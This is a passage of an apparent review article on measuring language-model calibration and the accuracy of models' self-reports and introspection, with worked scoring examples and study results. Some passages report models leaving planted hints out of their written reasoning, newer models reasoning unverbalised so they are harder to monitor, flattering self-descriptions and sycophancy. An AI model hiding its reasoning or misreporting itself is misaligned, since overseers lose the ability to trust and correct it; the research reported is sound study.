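The simplest way to get a confidence estimate from a model is to ask it for a percentage. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, contrast this stated confidence with estimates that researchers infer without asking the model.

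A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If it assigns 0.70 to "C" on a multiple-choice question, researchers can treat that as its confidence in C. For open-ended questions, they can have the model write an answer, ask it whether the answer is true, and use the probability it assigns to "true". *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) used this method and was an early demonstration that large models could be fairly well calibrated, though the models it tested are now long out of date.

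Researchers can also ask a model the same question ten times. If seven of the answers agree, they take its confidence in that answer to be 70%. Steyvers and Peters point out that Koriat has explained people's sense of certainty in a similar way. But a model that has learned a mistake may give the same wrong answer all ten times.

These methods can give very different results. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) tested Qwen2-VL, a small model that can read images, on pictures with various kinds of damage. The model's average stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90% in all 19 conditions, even in very low light, where only 22% of its answers were right. Yet confidence scores computed from inside the model separated right answers from wrong ones well in most conditions.

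*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with token probabilities for GPT-4o and two Llama models, and found that stated confidence was often slightly better calibrated. The models had reasoned in writing before they answered. Once a model has written "therefore the answer should be C", the token "C" has a probability close to 1, whether or not C is right.

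*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) examined activity inside Google's Gemma 3 27B just before it answered. This activity predicted both the model's stated confidence and its token-based confidence, but each measure contained information that the other lacked, so token probabilities aren't simply the model's true confidence.

A model's stated confidence also depends on how researchers ask for it. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) describes experiments in which over 75% of models' confidence ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on just three values. Ratings on a scale from 0 to 20 were more informative about which responses were right. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) reports that asking for a confidence score first, and for the answer in a separate step, reduced overconfidence. Two studies of the same model can therefore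 get different results because they asked in different ways, without either being wrong.

### Three scores and ten questions

Suppose two models each answer six of ten test questions correctly. Model A states 60% confidence in every answer. Model B states 90% confidence in each right answer and 50% in each wrong one.

Calibration error measures how far confidence departs from the share of answers that are right. Researchers sort the answers into groups with similar confidence, find the gap in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

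calibration error = sum over groups of (share of all answers in the group × |average confidence − share right|)

All of Model A's answers fall into one group, with average confidence of 0.60 and 0.60 of the answers right, so its calibration error is 0. Model B's answers form two groups:

0.6 × |0.90 − 1| + 0.4 × |0.50 − 0| = 0.06 + 0.20 = 0.26

The calibration error depends on how researchers group the answers. If they put all of Model B's answers into one group, its average confidence would be 0.74 and its calibration error only 0.14, because underconfidence on the right answers would partly cancel overconfidence on the wrong ones.

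The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and calculating the score doesn't require sorting answers into groups.

Model A: (6 × 0.40² + 4 × 0.60²) / 10 = 0.24

Model B: (6 × 0.10² + 4 × 0.50²) / 10 = 0.106

A model that states 50% confidence every time gets a Brier score of 0.25, and lower scores are better. The Brier score also rewards honest forecasts. A model with a 70% chance of being right can expect a score of 0.21 if it states 70% confidence, but 0.25 if it states 90%.

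Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is usually measured by the area under the curve (AUC or AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Model B's six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs, and the right answer has higher confidence in all of them, so its AUC is 1.0. Model A's pairs are all ties, so its AUC is 0.5, which is no better than chance.

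Two more invented models help to show what each score misses:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of ten | 6 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Confidence when right | 60% | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| Confidence when wrong | 60% | 50% | 99% | 90% |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0 |
| AUC | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.106 | 0.39 | 0.09 |

Model A looks perfect when judged by calibration error alone, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to double-check. Model B's confidence does, because it separates every wrong answer from the right ones.

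AUC alone can't distinguish Model B from Model C, but anyone who took Model C's 99% confidence at face value would trust all four of its wrong answers. Model C's confidence pattern comes from an example in Servajean and Servajean (2026), *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*.

The Brier score reflects both kinds of error, but it also depends on how much a model knows. Model D has the best score of the four because it gets more questions right, even though its confidence is just as uninformative as Model A's.

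### Separating metacognition from ability

AUC also depends on ability, though less obviously. A model's few errors on an easy task tend to be on borderline cases, where its confidence is low. Almost every case is borderline on a hard task, so the model's confidence differs less between right and wrong answers. A model could therefore get a higher AUC just because its task was easier. Fleming and Lau, in *How to measure metacognition*, cite Nelson's 1984 principle that a measure of metacognition should have no built-in relation to task performance.

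The best-known attempt to remove that relation starts from d' ("d-prime"), a measure of ability on tasks with two possible answers. Suppose a model has to tell positive sentences from negative ones. It labels 84% of the positive sentences "positive", but also 16% of the negative ones. The function z converts each proportion into a distance on a bell curve, in standard deviations:

d' = z(0.84) − z(0.16) ≈ 1 − (−1) = 2

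A model that guessed would have a d' of 0.

Meta-d' is on the same scale but comes from the confidence ratings. It is the d' that an ideal judge, who used all the available information when rating confidence, would need in order to produce those ratings. If the model's meta-d' is 1.5, then

M-ratio = meta-d' / d' = 1.5 / 2 = 0.75

An M-ratio of 1 means the confidence ratings are as informative as the model's ability on the task allows, and a lower ratio means the ratings leave out some of the information used to produce the answers.

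Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures on existing data from people who had made two-choice judgments and rated their confidence. These are the results for three of them:

| Measure | Effect of an easier task (Cohen's *d*) | Agreement between odd and even trials | Agreement between days |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 2.29 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
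| Meta-d' | 2.47 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| M-ratio | −0.18 | 0.85 | 0.42 |

Cohen's *d* expresses a difference in standard deviations, and a value above 0.8 usually counts as large. By that standard, making the task easier raised people's AUC and meta-d' by a very large amount. Dividing by d' removed nearly all of this effect, leaving a small one in the opposite direction.

The M-ratio was much less stable from day to day, even with 400 trials a day. AUC looks more stable, but perhaps only because it partly reflects ability, which was also stable (0.84 for d'). The day-to-day figures come from a single dataset of 70 people, so they need replication. The agreement between odd and even trials in the table is for 100 trials, and with 50 it fell to an average of 0.42 across the 17 measures.

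People's average confidence, by contrast, hardly changed from one day to the next (above 0.86). How well their confidence tracked their accuracy was either unstable or harder to measure.

Researchers can give AI models far more trials than people would tolerate. Servajean and Servajean gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 three tasks with at least 10,000 sentences each. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. After each judgment they rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

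The M-ratios ran from about 0.65 to 0.90, so the confidence ratings were informative but never reached the ideal. AUC rose and fell with ability on the task, with a rank correlation of 0.9. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, AUC differed significantly between tasks while the M-ratio did not. Mistral's confidence ratings on the speech-or-writing task had a higher M-ratio but a lower AUC than DeepSeek's on the positive-or-negative task. A buyer who chose between models on AUC could therefore mistake ability on the task for self-knowledge.

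Rahnev advises against using the M-ratio when accuracy on a two-choice task is below about 69%, because dividing by a d' close to zero can give extreme values. The M-ratio also doesn't measure overconfidence, by design, so Model C could do well on it. And most questions people ask chatbots have more than two possible answers. An early version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) used the M-ratio for open-ended questions, but a later version replaced it because the measure isn't well defined for them.

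### Results for recent models

In the hardest recent test, reported in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it was at least 50% confident of settling. The model gave a probability for each and then worked on them for about three weeks. The researchers removed 13 entries, mostly because someone had already solved them or the wording was faulty. The model solved nine of the remaining 87, with computer-checked proofs, while its probabilities implied it would solve about 54.

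| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average stated chance | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The calibration error was 0.51. The Brier score was 0.35, where lower is better. Giving 50% for every problem would have scored 0.25, and giving 10% would have scored about 0.09. A well-calibrated forecaster's 60% estimates come true 60% of the time even on problems the forecaster chose, so letting the model choose its problems doesn't excuse these scores. Because the model chose them, though, the study can't show how it rates problems it considers unpromising.

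The probabilities still helped somewhat in ranking the problems. The model solved four of the 17 problems to which it had given at least 75%, and five of the other 70. The AUC was 0.71, but with only nine successes the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9. Several of the nine also had related proofs, which weakens the evidence further.

On easy questions, a model from the same family was almost exactly right about itself. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave several models a quiz that involved reading values from pictures of charts and tables. GPT-5.6-sol answered 97.1% correctly and stated an average confidence of 97.9%. Anthropic's Fable 5 had the same accuracy but stated only 89.3%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the least accurate of the three, at 84.3%, and stated 97.8%. (The quiz had only 34 underlying questions, each in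 three variants, and matching averages are a weak form of calibration, as Model A shows.)

Whether a model is overconfident depends on the questions. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, on five question sets with fixed answers. Average confidence was 88% and accuracy 79%, but the models were overconfident on hard sets and underconfident on easy ones, as people are.

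The researchers wrote LifeEval to vary difficulty without changing the type of question. Each question gives a model a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and states how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables supply the real probability. For the one-year margin, the models' stated confidence averaged 34%, while the real probability was under 10%. For the 20-year margin, it averaged 80.5%, while the real probability was 92%. Their confidence rose as the task got easier, but less than the real probability did.

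Models that reason at length before answering had an average calibration error of 0.04 on LifeEval, compared with 0.15 for the others. Claude Haiku 3 had the largest gap between its average confidence (80%) and its average chance of being right (53%).

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some required careful calculation, and others were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, 0.103. Five of the models scored worse than 0.1875, which they could have expected from guessing at random and giving 25% each time. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

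The volunteer and Gemini had about the same Brier score, but Gemini got 82.7% of the questions right and the volunteer 70.5%. Anyone who always states their own average accuracy as their confidence gets a Brier score of accuracy × (1 − accuracy), which is 0.143 for Gemini and 0.208 for the volunteer. Gemini's actual score was 28% below that baseline, and the volunteer's was about 50% below. By this calculation, the volunteer was better at telling which answers were right, and Gemini made up the difference by answering more questions correctly. One volunteer can't represent people in general.

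*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared people and older chatbots more directly, on tasks that included forecasting and a picture-guessing game. An early poster with the same title (Cash, Oppenheimer and Christie, 2024) covers predictions of American football games. ChatGPT was well calibrated, Google's Bard was somewhat overconfident and people were slightly underconfident. But for all three, confidence was only weakly related to whether a prediction came true, with rank correlations of 0.05 to 0.24.

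The researchers also asked people and chatbots to estimate their scores before and after some of the tasks. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* gives the example of people who expected 18 correct answers and got 15, who would typically lower their estimate to about 16 afterwards. The chatbots didn't make this kind of adjustment, and their estimates did not improve after they had done the task.

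Training may contribute to models' overconfidence. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4's answer probabilities became less well calibrated after training with human feedback, possibly because the systems that score answers during training tend to favour confident ones. If so, developers have given models something like a social desirability bias by rewarding answers that sound sure. Unlike the human version, this bias is easy to detect by comparing a model's confidence with the share of answers it gets right.

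### Good forecasts without self-observation

A model can be well calibrated without observing anything about its own state. Model A needs only its usual accuracy on such questions, about 60%. LifeEval doesn't require even that, because the right confidence depends on death rates, which a model could look up in life tables.

Good discrimination doesn't settle the matter either, because a model can get it from the topic. Suppose a quiz has 100 questions on geography, of which a model gets 90 right, and 100 on medieval coins, of which it gets 30 right. It gives 90% for every geography question and 30% for every coin question. Its calibration error is 0, and its AUC is

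(90 × 70 + ½ × (90 × 10 + 30 × 70)) / (120 × 80) = 0.81

That is higher than the 0.71 for the mathematical conjectures and well into the range researchers would call informative. Yet within each topic, the model's confidence does not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones at all. Someone who knew the two averages could have produced the same confidence figures without seeing any of the answers.

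Real models seem to rely heavily on cues of this kind. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks, yes or no. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which ones were hard and differed mainly in how readily they answered yes. If these answers reflected each model's particular strengths, then when one model answered yes and another no, the one that answered yes should have been more likely to succeed. It was only slightly more likely to, and the difference disappeared after the researchers accounted for some models being better overall. Claude's self-assessments matched Gemini's performance about as well as Claude's own.

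The researchers asked the models only for a yes-or-no prediction of whether they could solve a problem, before any attempt. A model could be poor at this but good at detecting problems in an answer it has just worked out. On mathematics questions, some models started solving the problem when asked whether they could. Moran and Whiting treat this as a way round the test, though a sensible student would do the same.

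*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) shows that a model's chance of answering correctly depends on more than a question's general difficulty. The researchers compared attempts at questions that three other models had found equally hard. An estimate based on a record of the model's own past attempts still separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC 0.05 higher than that of the model's stated confidence. Stated confidence therefore reflects only part of what is specific to the model. But a record of past attempts is evidence that anyone could consult.

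*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tests whether a model's stated confidence changes when it expresses doubt while working. It compares confidence just before and just after phrases such as "wait" and "I made a mistake" in the written reasoning of two models that read images. Confidence moved by no more than two percentage points in 78.5% of cases for Qwen3-VL and 49% for VL-Calibration, and neither model's confidence consistently fell after a doubt. In one case, Qwen3-VL corrected itself repeatedly, reached a wrong answer and rated its confidence 9 out of 10. The phrases may be habits of style, like the "I suppose" that earns no marks from the Berlin raters, in which case they would be no reason for confidence to change.

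Developers can also train a model on the score. Steyvers and Peters describe training that rewards a model for conveying its uncertainty accurately to a listener. This training makes stated confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones, which helps users decide which answers to check. But the reward is the same whether the model has learned to draw on information about its own processing or has only learned which topics it tends to get wrong. Distinguishing the two requires a test of privileged access, in which the model has to predict its own results better than an outsider with the same evidence can.

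## What AI models say about their traits, reasoning and inner states

Besides stating its confidence, an AI model can describe itself as cautious, explain why it chose an answer, or report what it is "thinking" about. These statements have no answer key, so researchers have to check them in other ways. They can compare a claim about character with what the model does in other tasks. To check an explanation, they can change the prompt and see whether the answer changes. To check a report about an inner state, they can induce that state and see whether the model reports it.

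### Personality questionnaires

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 chat models two questionnaires written for people. One measures the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and the other self-regulation. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model answered every item 27 times, under different standing instructions and levels of randomness.

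The same models then did four tasks adapted from psychology:

- **Risk-taking:** decide how many of 32 cards to turn over, when good cards earn points and bad cards lose them.
- **Implicit bias:** match names typical of different social groups with words such as "good" and "bad".
- **Honesty:** answer factual questions, some of them about invented things, and state a confidence level both at once and on review.
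- **Sycophancy:** answer a moral dilemma, then answer it again after reading that the user disagrees.

Research on people suggested which direction the link between each trait and each task should run. For example, more agreeable models would be expected to give in to users more often. Only about 24% of the links were statistically significant. That is more than chance would produce, but only 52% of the significant links ran in the expected direction, compared with 50% by chance. The largest Qwen model matched the expected direction in 82% of cases. No other model was clearly above chance.

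Han and colleagues also gave models an agreeable character through the prompt. Their self-rated agreeableness rose sharply, while their sycophancy changed little and inconsistently.

Six of the models were also available in their original form, before developers had trained them to follow instructions. That training made the models describe themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic, and it reduced the variation in their Big Five scores by about 40%. The trained models' answers still predicted their behaviour poorly, so the consistency of those answers is not good evidence that they are accurate.

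Models also tend to give flattering answers about themselves. Han and colleagues cite studies in which models rated themselves unusually high on agreeableness and low on neuroticism, and others in which small changes to the prompt shifted the scores.

Training can lead a model to describe itself flatteringly, without the wish to impress or the inflated self-image that can bias a person's answers. Developers train models on responses that people approve of, and people approve of an assistant that sounds calm, kind and open-minded. This training makes a model more likely to describe itself that way, whether or not it behaves that way. Developers at different companies reward similar answers, so all the models in a comparison can share the bias. If a model agrees with "I always try to look at all sides of a problem", its answer might only reflect the kind of response its training favoured.

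### More specific questions

Personality traits may have been too hard a test, because they predict particular actions poorly in people too, with correlations rarely above 0.20. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, used questions about specific behaviour instead. One was about intending to flip cards carefully in a particular card game, whereas a personality item might be "I see myself as someone who is cautious". In people, stated intentions of this kind correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

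The researchers ran 11 models under 54 combinations of settings each. They then checked whether the settings that produced more careful intentions also produced more careful play, and did the same for the other tasks. These are the average correlations:

| Behaviour | Questions and task in the same conversation | In separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
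| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the specific questions predicted behaviour much better than the Big Five, whose best correlations on the first three tasks were only 0.06 to 0.07. But the model could then read its own answers while doing the task. Asking a model about a policy also nudged it towards following that policy, so the questionnaire changed the behaviour it was meant to predict.

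This explains the result for sycophancy. Models gave fairly similar self-reports in the two arrangements (a correlation of 0.59), but their sycophancy in one was unrelated to their sycophancy in the other (−0.02). When the conversations were separate, only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, had a clearly positive overall correlation between self-reports and behavior. Separate conversations are more realistic, since a developer who asks a model about itself wants to know how it will treat users who never see the answer.

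The negative correlations for implicit bias mean that models gave more stereotyped answers under the settings where they expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected this, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. Anyone who relied on the models' stated intentions would have wrongly expected less stereotyping under those settings.

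### Knowledge of itself or of AI in general

A correct self-description may still reveal nothing about the particular model. Someone who has read a lot about AI assistants could guess that any given one is polite. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested for this by asking models about "capable AI agents in general" as well as about themselves.

Researchers used nine tests of behaviour and models from six companies, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. In one test, a model answered exam questions correctly and a user then insisted it was wrong. The researchers measured how often the model gave in for each subject, and asked it to predict those rates. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give in, whatever the subject, and that capable AI assistants in general wouldn't either.

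Across the nine tests, predictions correlated with actual behaviour as follows:

| What the model had to go on | Asked about itself | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16, asked about AI agents in general |
| Its own record in other situations | 0.19 | 0.28, a different model reading the same record |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28, asked about AI agents in general |

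More information improved predictions of a model's behaviour, but asking the model about itself did not. The best predictor was the average behaviour of the other models, which correlated with the model's own behaviour at 0.53.

This would mean little if all models behaved alike, because there would be nothing distinctive about each one to know. They nearly did on one of the nine tests, but on others most of the measurable variation was specific to the model. The evidence is weakest for long, multi-step tasks, where the models saw only the opening situation and the rest may simply have been hard to forecast.

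The one clear effect of asking about "you" was that, when a high rate meant harmful behaviour, models estimated their own rate to be about 15 percentage points lower than that of AI agents in general. This resembles the bias blind spot in people. So a developer who can't test a behaviour directly would do at least as well asking a model about AI agents in general as asking it about itself.

### Dispositions learned in training

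Models can sometimes describe a disposition that nobody has described to them. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of a behaviour, such as choosing the riskier option in financial decisions or writing insecure code. Although the examples never described the behaviour, the models could often describe it after training, and one trained to write insecure code reported that its code was insecure.

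General knowledge of AI assistants can't explain this, since most assistants don't write insecure code on purpose. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites further examples and adds that training can improve the ability. In one example, Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights. A model might learn to give a flat's rent three times as much weight as its size. The models could then report these weights accurately. Because the weights were random, an outsider could not have guessed them from what AI models are usually like.

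In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) note that such reports may come from stored knowledge rather than from observing a decision as it is made. A person can likewise know that she is impatient without noticing when she is being impatient. Stored knowledge would be good enough for predicting behaviour.

But ordinary self-descriptions seem to be much less accurate than these. Those models had learned one strong, uniform disposition from many similar examples, while most of a model's tendencies vary with the situation. Blandfort and Pawar tried to teach four models about their tendencies by training them on records of their own behaviour. The models became better at the kind of prediction they had practised, but the gains did not carry over broadly to other kinds. The training also changed how the models behaved, so their self-descriptions were partly out of date.

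### Accounts of reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and most will explain an answer on request. Researchers can check either account if they have planted one of the real causes of the answer themselves.

*Agentic Large Language Models* describes a 2023 experiment in which the first option was the correct answer in every worked multiple-choice example in the prompt. Models began to favour the first option. When asked to explain their choices, they generally gave plausible reasons that had nothing to do with the option's position.

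Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, planted hints about the answer and looked for cases where the model switched to the hinted option. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. So in most of these cases, the written reasoning was missing something that had changed the answer.

If a model leaves a hint out of its written reasoning, the rest of that reasoning can still be true. The model may have worked through the steps it wrote down, and the hint may have settled its choice of answer. People also make up explanations for their own behaviour, as psychologists have known since the 1970s. But someone reading the reasoning to find out whether a model cheated needs to know whether it used the hint.

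Words that suggest self-checking are weak evidence of it too. In the study of image-reading models described earlier, the model's confidence often barely changed after phrases such as "wait".

Newer models may write down less of the reasoning behind their answers. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, also cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

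Researchers can test an explanation without planting anything if the explanation implies a prediction. Suppose a model recommends a cheap laptop and explains that the user mentioned being a student. If that is the reason, deleting the mention should make the recommendation less likely. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used changes of this kind to evaluate explanations in realistic conversations, and also trained two small models to judge claims about how they would behave if a prompt were different. Both improved considerably, even on prompts from a source not used in training. This does not show that they learned to observe themselves, because a model can learn how it behaves from the training examples, as an outsider would.

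### Inner states that researchers set

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. In concept injection, researchers change these numbers and ask the model whether it detects a change. They know the right answer because they decided whether to make the change.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) asked Claude models to talk about a word, such as "bread", and recorded their activations just before they answered. Lindsey subtracted the average activations for other words to get a pattern that represented bread. Lindsey then told the models that researchers could inject thoughts into them, added the pattern to their activations in some trials, and asked whether they detected anything.

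To succeed, a model had to coherently report an injected thought and name the concept correctly. It also had to report the injection before using the word for the concept. Otherwise, a model that had already written about bread, for example, could infer the injection from its own text, as an outside reader could.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials with the best settings. None of the publicly released Claude models raised a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection. The injections did not make the model more likely to answer yes to unrelated yes-or-no questions, so a general bias toward yes does not explain the result.

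In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything but added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". The concept had affected the model's wording but not its answer about whether it detected anything. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, its answers in just two of 50 trials suggested that it had noticed the injection. Even in successful trials, only the detection and the name of the concept could be checked. Opus 4.1 sometimes added that the thought felt intense or out of place, but it may have made this up.

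In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word into the model's previous reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. Normally the model called the word an accident. If Lindsey had also injected the matching concept earlier in the conversation, the model tended to say the word was intentional and give a reason for choosing it. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier internal state, not just on the text, but the answer was still false because the model had not chosen the word.

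### Replications and false alarms

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* repeated the injection test on open models, whose internal workings outside researchers can examine. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives these figures for Google's Gemma 3 27B:

| Version of Gemma 3 27B | Reported an injection when there was one | Also named the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training as an assistant | about 40% | not given here | 42.3% |
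| After training as an assistant | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| After training, with refusals disabled | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

The first version's 40% is not evidence that it detected injections, because it reported them just as often when there were none. Training the model as an assistant removed the false alarms. In a second open model, the false alarms disappeared when developers trained it on pairs of responses to prefer the better one, but not when they trained it only to imitate good responses.

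For the last version in the table, the researchers removed the internal pattern that leads the model to refuse requests. They suspected that Gemma was failing to report injections it could detect because training had taught it to deny having thoughts. The large rise in detection supports this explanation. Training on approved answers can therefore make a model's self-reports too modest as well as too flattering, so a denial is weak evidence that a model has nothing to report.

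Detecting an injection and identifying its content also seem to be separate abilities. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found that two large open models could detect that something had been injected without being able to identify it. When they had to name it, they tended to guess something concrete and pleasant.

The wording of the prompt matters here, as it does for questionnaires. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 75.2% to 37.9% when it was given a document that encouraged introspection. A similar document improved a Qwen model's results.

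### Noticing an injection or noticing something odd

A model that reports an injected thought may have detected only that something was unusual. In Lindsey's main experiment, the trials with an injection were the only unusual ones, so the success rate can't show whether the model detected the thought itself.

Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the activations unchanged but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a certain concept. A model that can detect tampering with its activations should not report an injection in these trials.

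Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B both detected real injections with few false alarms on ordinary trials, as Claude had. But they also often reported an injection when only the prompt was odd. That mistake is understandable, because they could only report an injection or nothing. The researchers therefore added a third option, that someone had manipulated the text. With that option, Llama performed near chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

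Singh and colleagues could not run this test on the Claude models that Lindsey used. Those models had done well on a related task, repeating a sentence correctly while naming a concept injected as they read it. They may therefore be better than Llama and Qwen at separating text from injected thoughts, but the related task didn't require them to say where an oddity came from.

Singh and colleagues count a model's accurate report as introspection only if the model also represents its own state as a state, for example as "my normal processing was disturbed". A simple program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a number passed a threshold might be right every time without monitoring itself in this sense. Lindsey accepts a similar requirement and says that the experiments offer only indirect evidence that Claude meets it. A reliable threshold would be enough for a developer who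 wants a warning of tampering, as long as strange prompts didn't also trigger it.

### Neurofeedback

In neurofeedback, people watch a live reading of their own brain activity and learn to control it. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) adapted the idea for language models without injecting anything. Singh and colleagues explain the method and repeat it with controls.

Ji-An and colleagues give a model short sentences about moral behaviour, such as one about telling a crying baby "I loved her". For each sentence, they take a measurement from the model's activations and label it high or low. They then show the model a list of the labelled sentences and ask it to label new ones. Models do considerably better than chance, which the researchers take as evidence that models can monitor their internal activity.

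But the labels also reflect what the sentences mean. If "high" nearly always goes with bad behaviour, a model can learn that rule from the list, as a human reader could. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier that used only the words of each sentence, before the model processed them further. For one kind of label, the classifier matched or beat the model's own predictions.

They also shuffled the moral judgments used to construct the measurement, so that it was unrelated to morality, and made labels from the result. The models' accuracy on these labels fell almost to what they would get by always giving the more common label. Success in the original test is therefore no evidence that models have access to their activations. They might still have some access, because they might be able to monitor meaningful states but not an arbitrary mixture of numbers, just as people can't report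 on an arbitrary set of their neurons.

A related test had the same weakness. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026) gave models false statements, such as that Rome is the capital of France, and measured how strongly the models' activations represented the true and false beliefs. Llama 3 70B correctly predicted the strength of the true belief in 46% of cases and the strength of the false belief in 54%. A classifier that saw only the names "France" and "Rome" did slightly better, at 50% and 55%.

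Ji-An and colleagues also found that models could partly control the measurement when instructed to. Singh and colleagues point out that a model could do this by writing a different kind of sentence, which models can clearly do. To avoid this problem, Lindsey had Claude models copy a fixed sentence while "thinking about" an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". The word's pattern appeared in their activations, and was stronger than when they were told not to think about it.

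### Predicting oneself better than an outsider can

All the controls above test for privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates the idea with hunger. You can tell that you are hungry without observing your own behaviour, but other people have to rely on it.

In the standard test for AI, researchers train two models, Model A and Model B, to predict Model A's behaviour from many examples of it. Since both learn from the same examples, Model A should do better only if it can draw on something that Model B lacks.

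Binder and colleagues (2024) found that models passed this test. After training, a model predicted its own behaviour in hypothetical situations more accurately than a second model trained on the same data could predict it. Singh and colleagues call the second model equally informed, but think the first may succeed by simulating its own response. For example, if asked whether its answer to a question would begin with a vowel, it could work out the answer internally and check the first letter. That would be privileged access, because the second model can't run the first model's computations, but it wouldn't require the first model to monitor them.

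Song and colleagues (2025) found no such advantage when they asked models about language. The probabilities a model assigns to sentences reflect what it has learned about grammar. They compared these probabilities with the model's answers to direct questions about whether sentences were grammatical. The model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of similar models.

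The two results are compatible because Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict their own behavior, while Song and colleagues asked about knowledge that models had picked up in ordinary training. A developer who questions a model that has had no such special training is doing something closer to what Song and colleagues did.

Comsa and Shanahan (2025) reported that a model could identify its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choice is, after writing a sentence. In later work, Song and colleagues found that when they asked for a "crazy" sentence, the model generally reported a high temperature whatever the real setting was. It was judging the style of the sentence, as any reader could. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), models also predicted their own temperature no better than they predicted other models'.

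More recent uses of the two-model test have had mixed results. *Would this change your answer?* applied it to Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, the two small models that had learned to judge how a changed prompt would affect their behaviour. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. However, Li and colleagues (2026) found an advantage for self-prediction when models had to explain the effect of planted hints.

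Blandfort and Pawar suggest why models might predict their individual answers better than their general tendencies. A model given one prompt can work out its response, but that computation contains no record of how often the model gives in to users across a thousand conversations. If this is right, a model filling in a personality questionnaire would need a record of its past behaviour, because access to its current activations would not help. In their tests, another model could use that record at least as well as the model itself.

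### Translating internal activity into text

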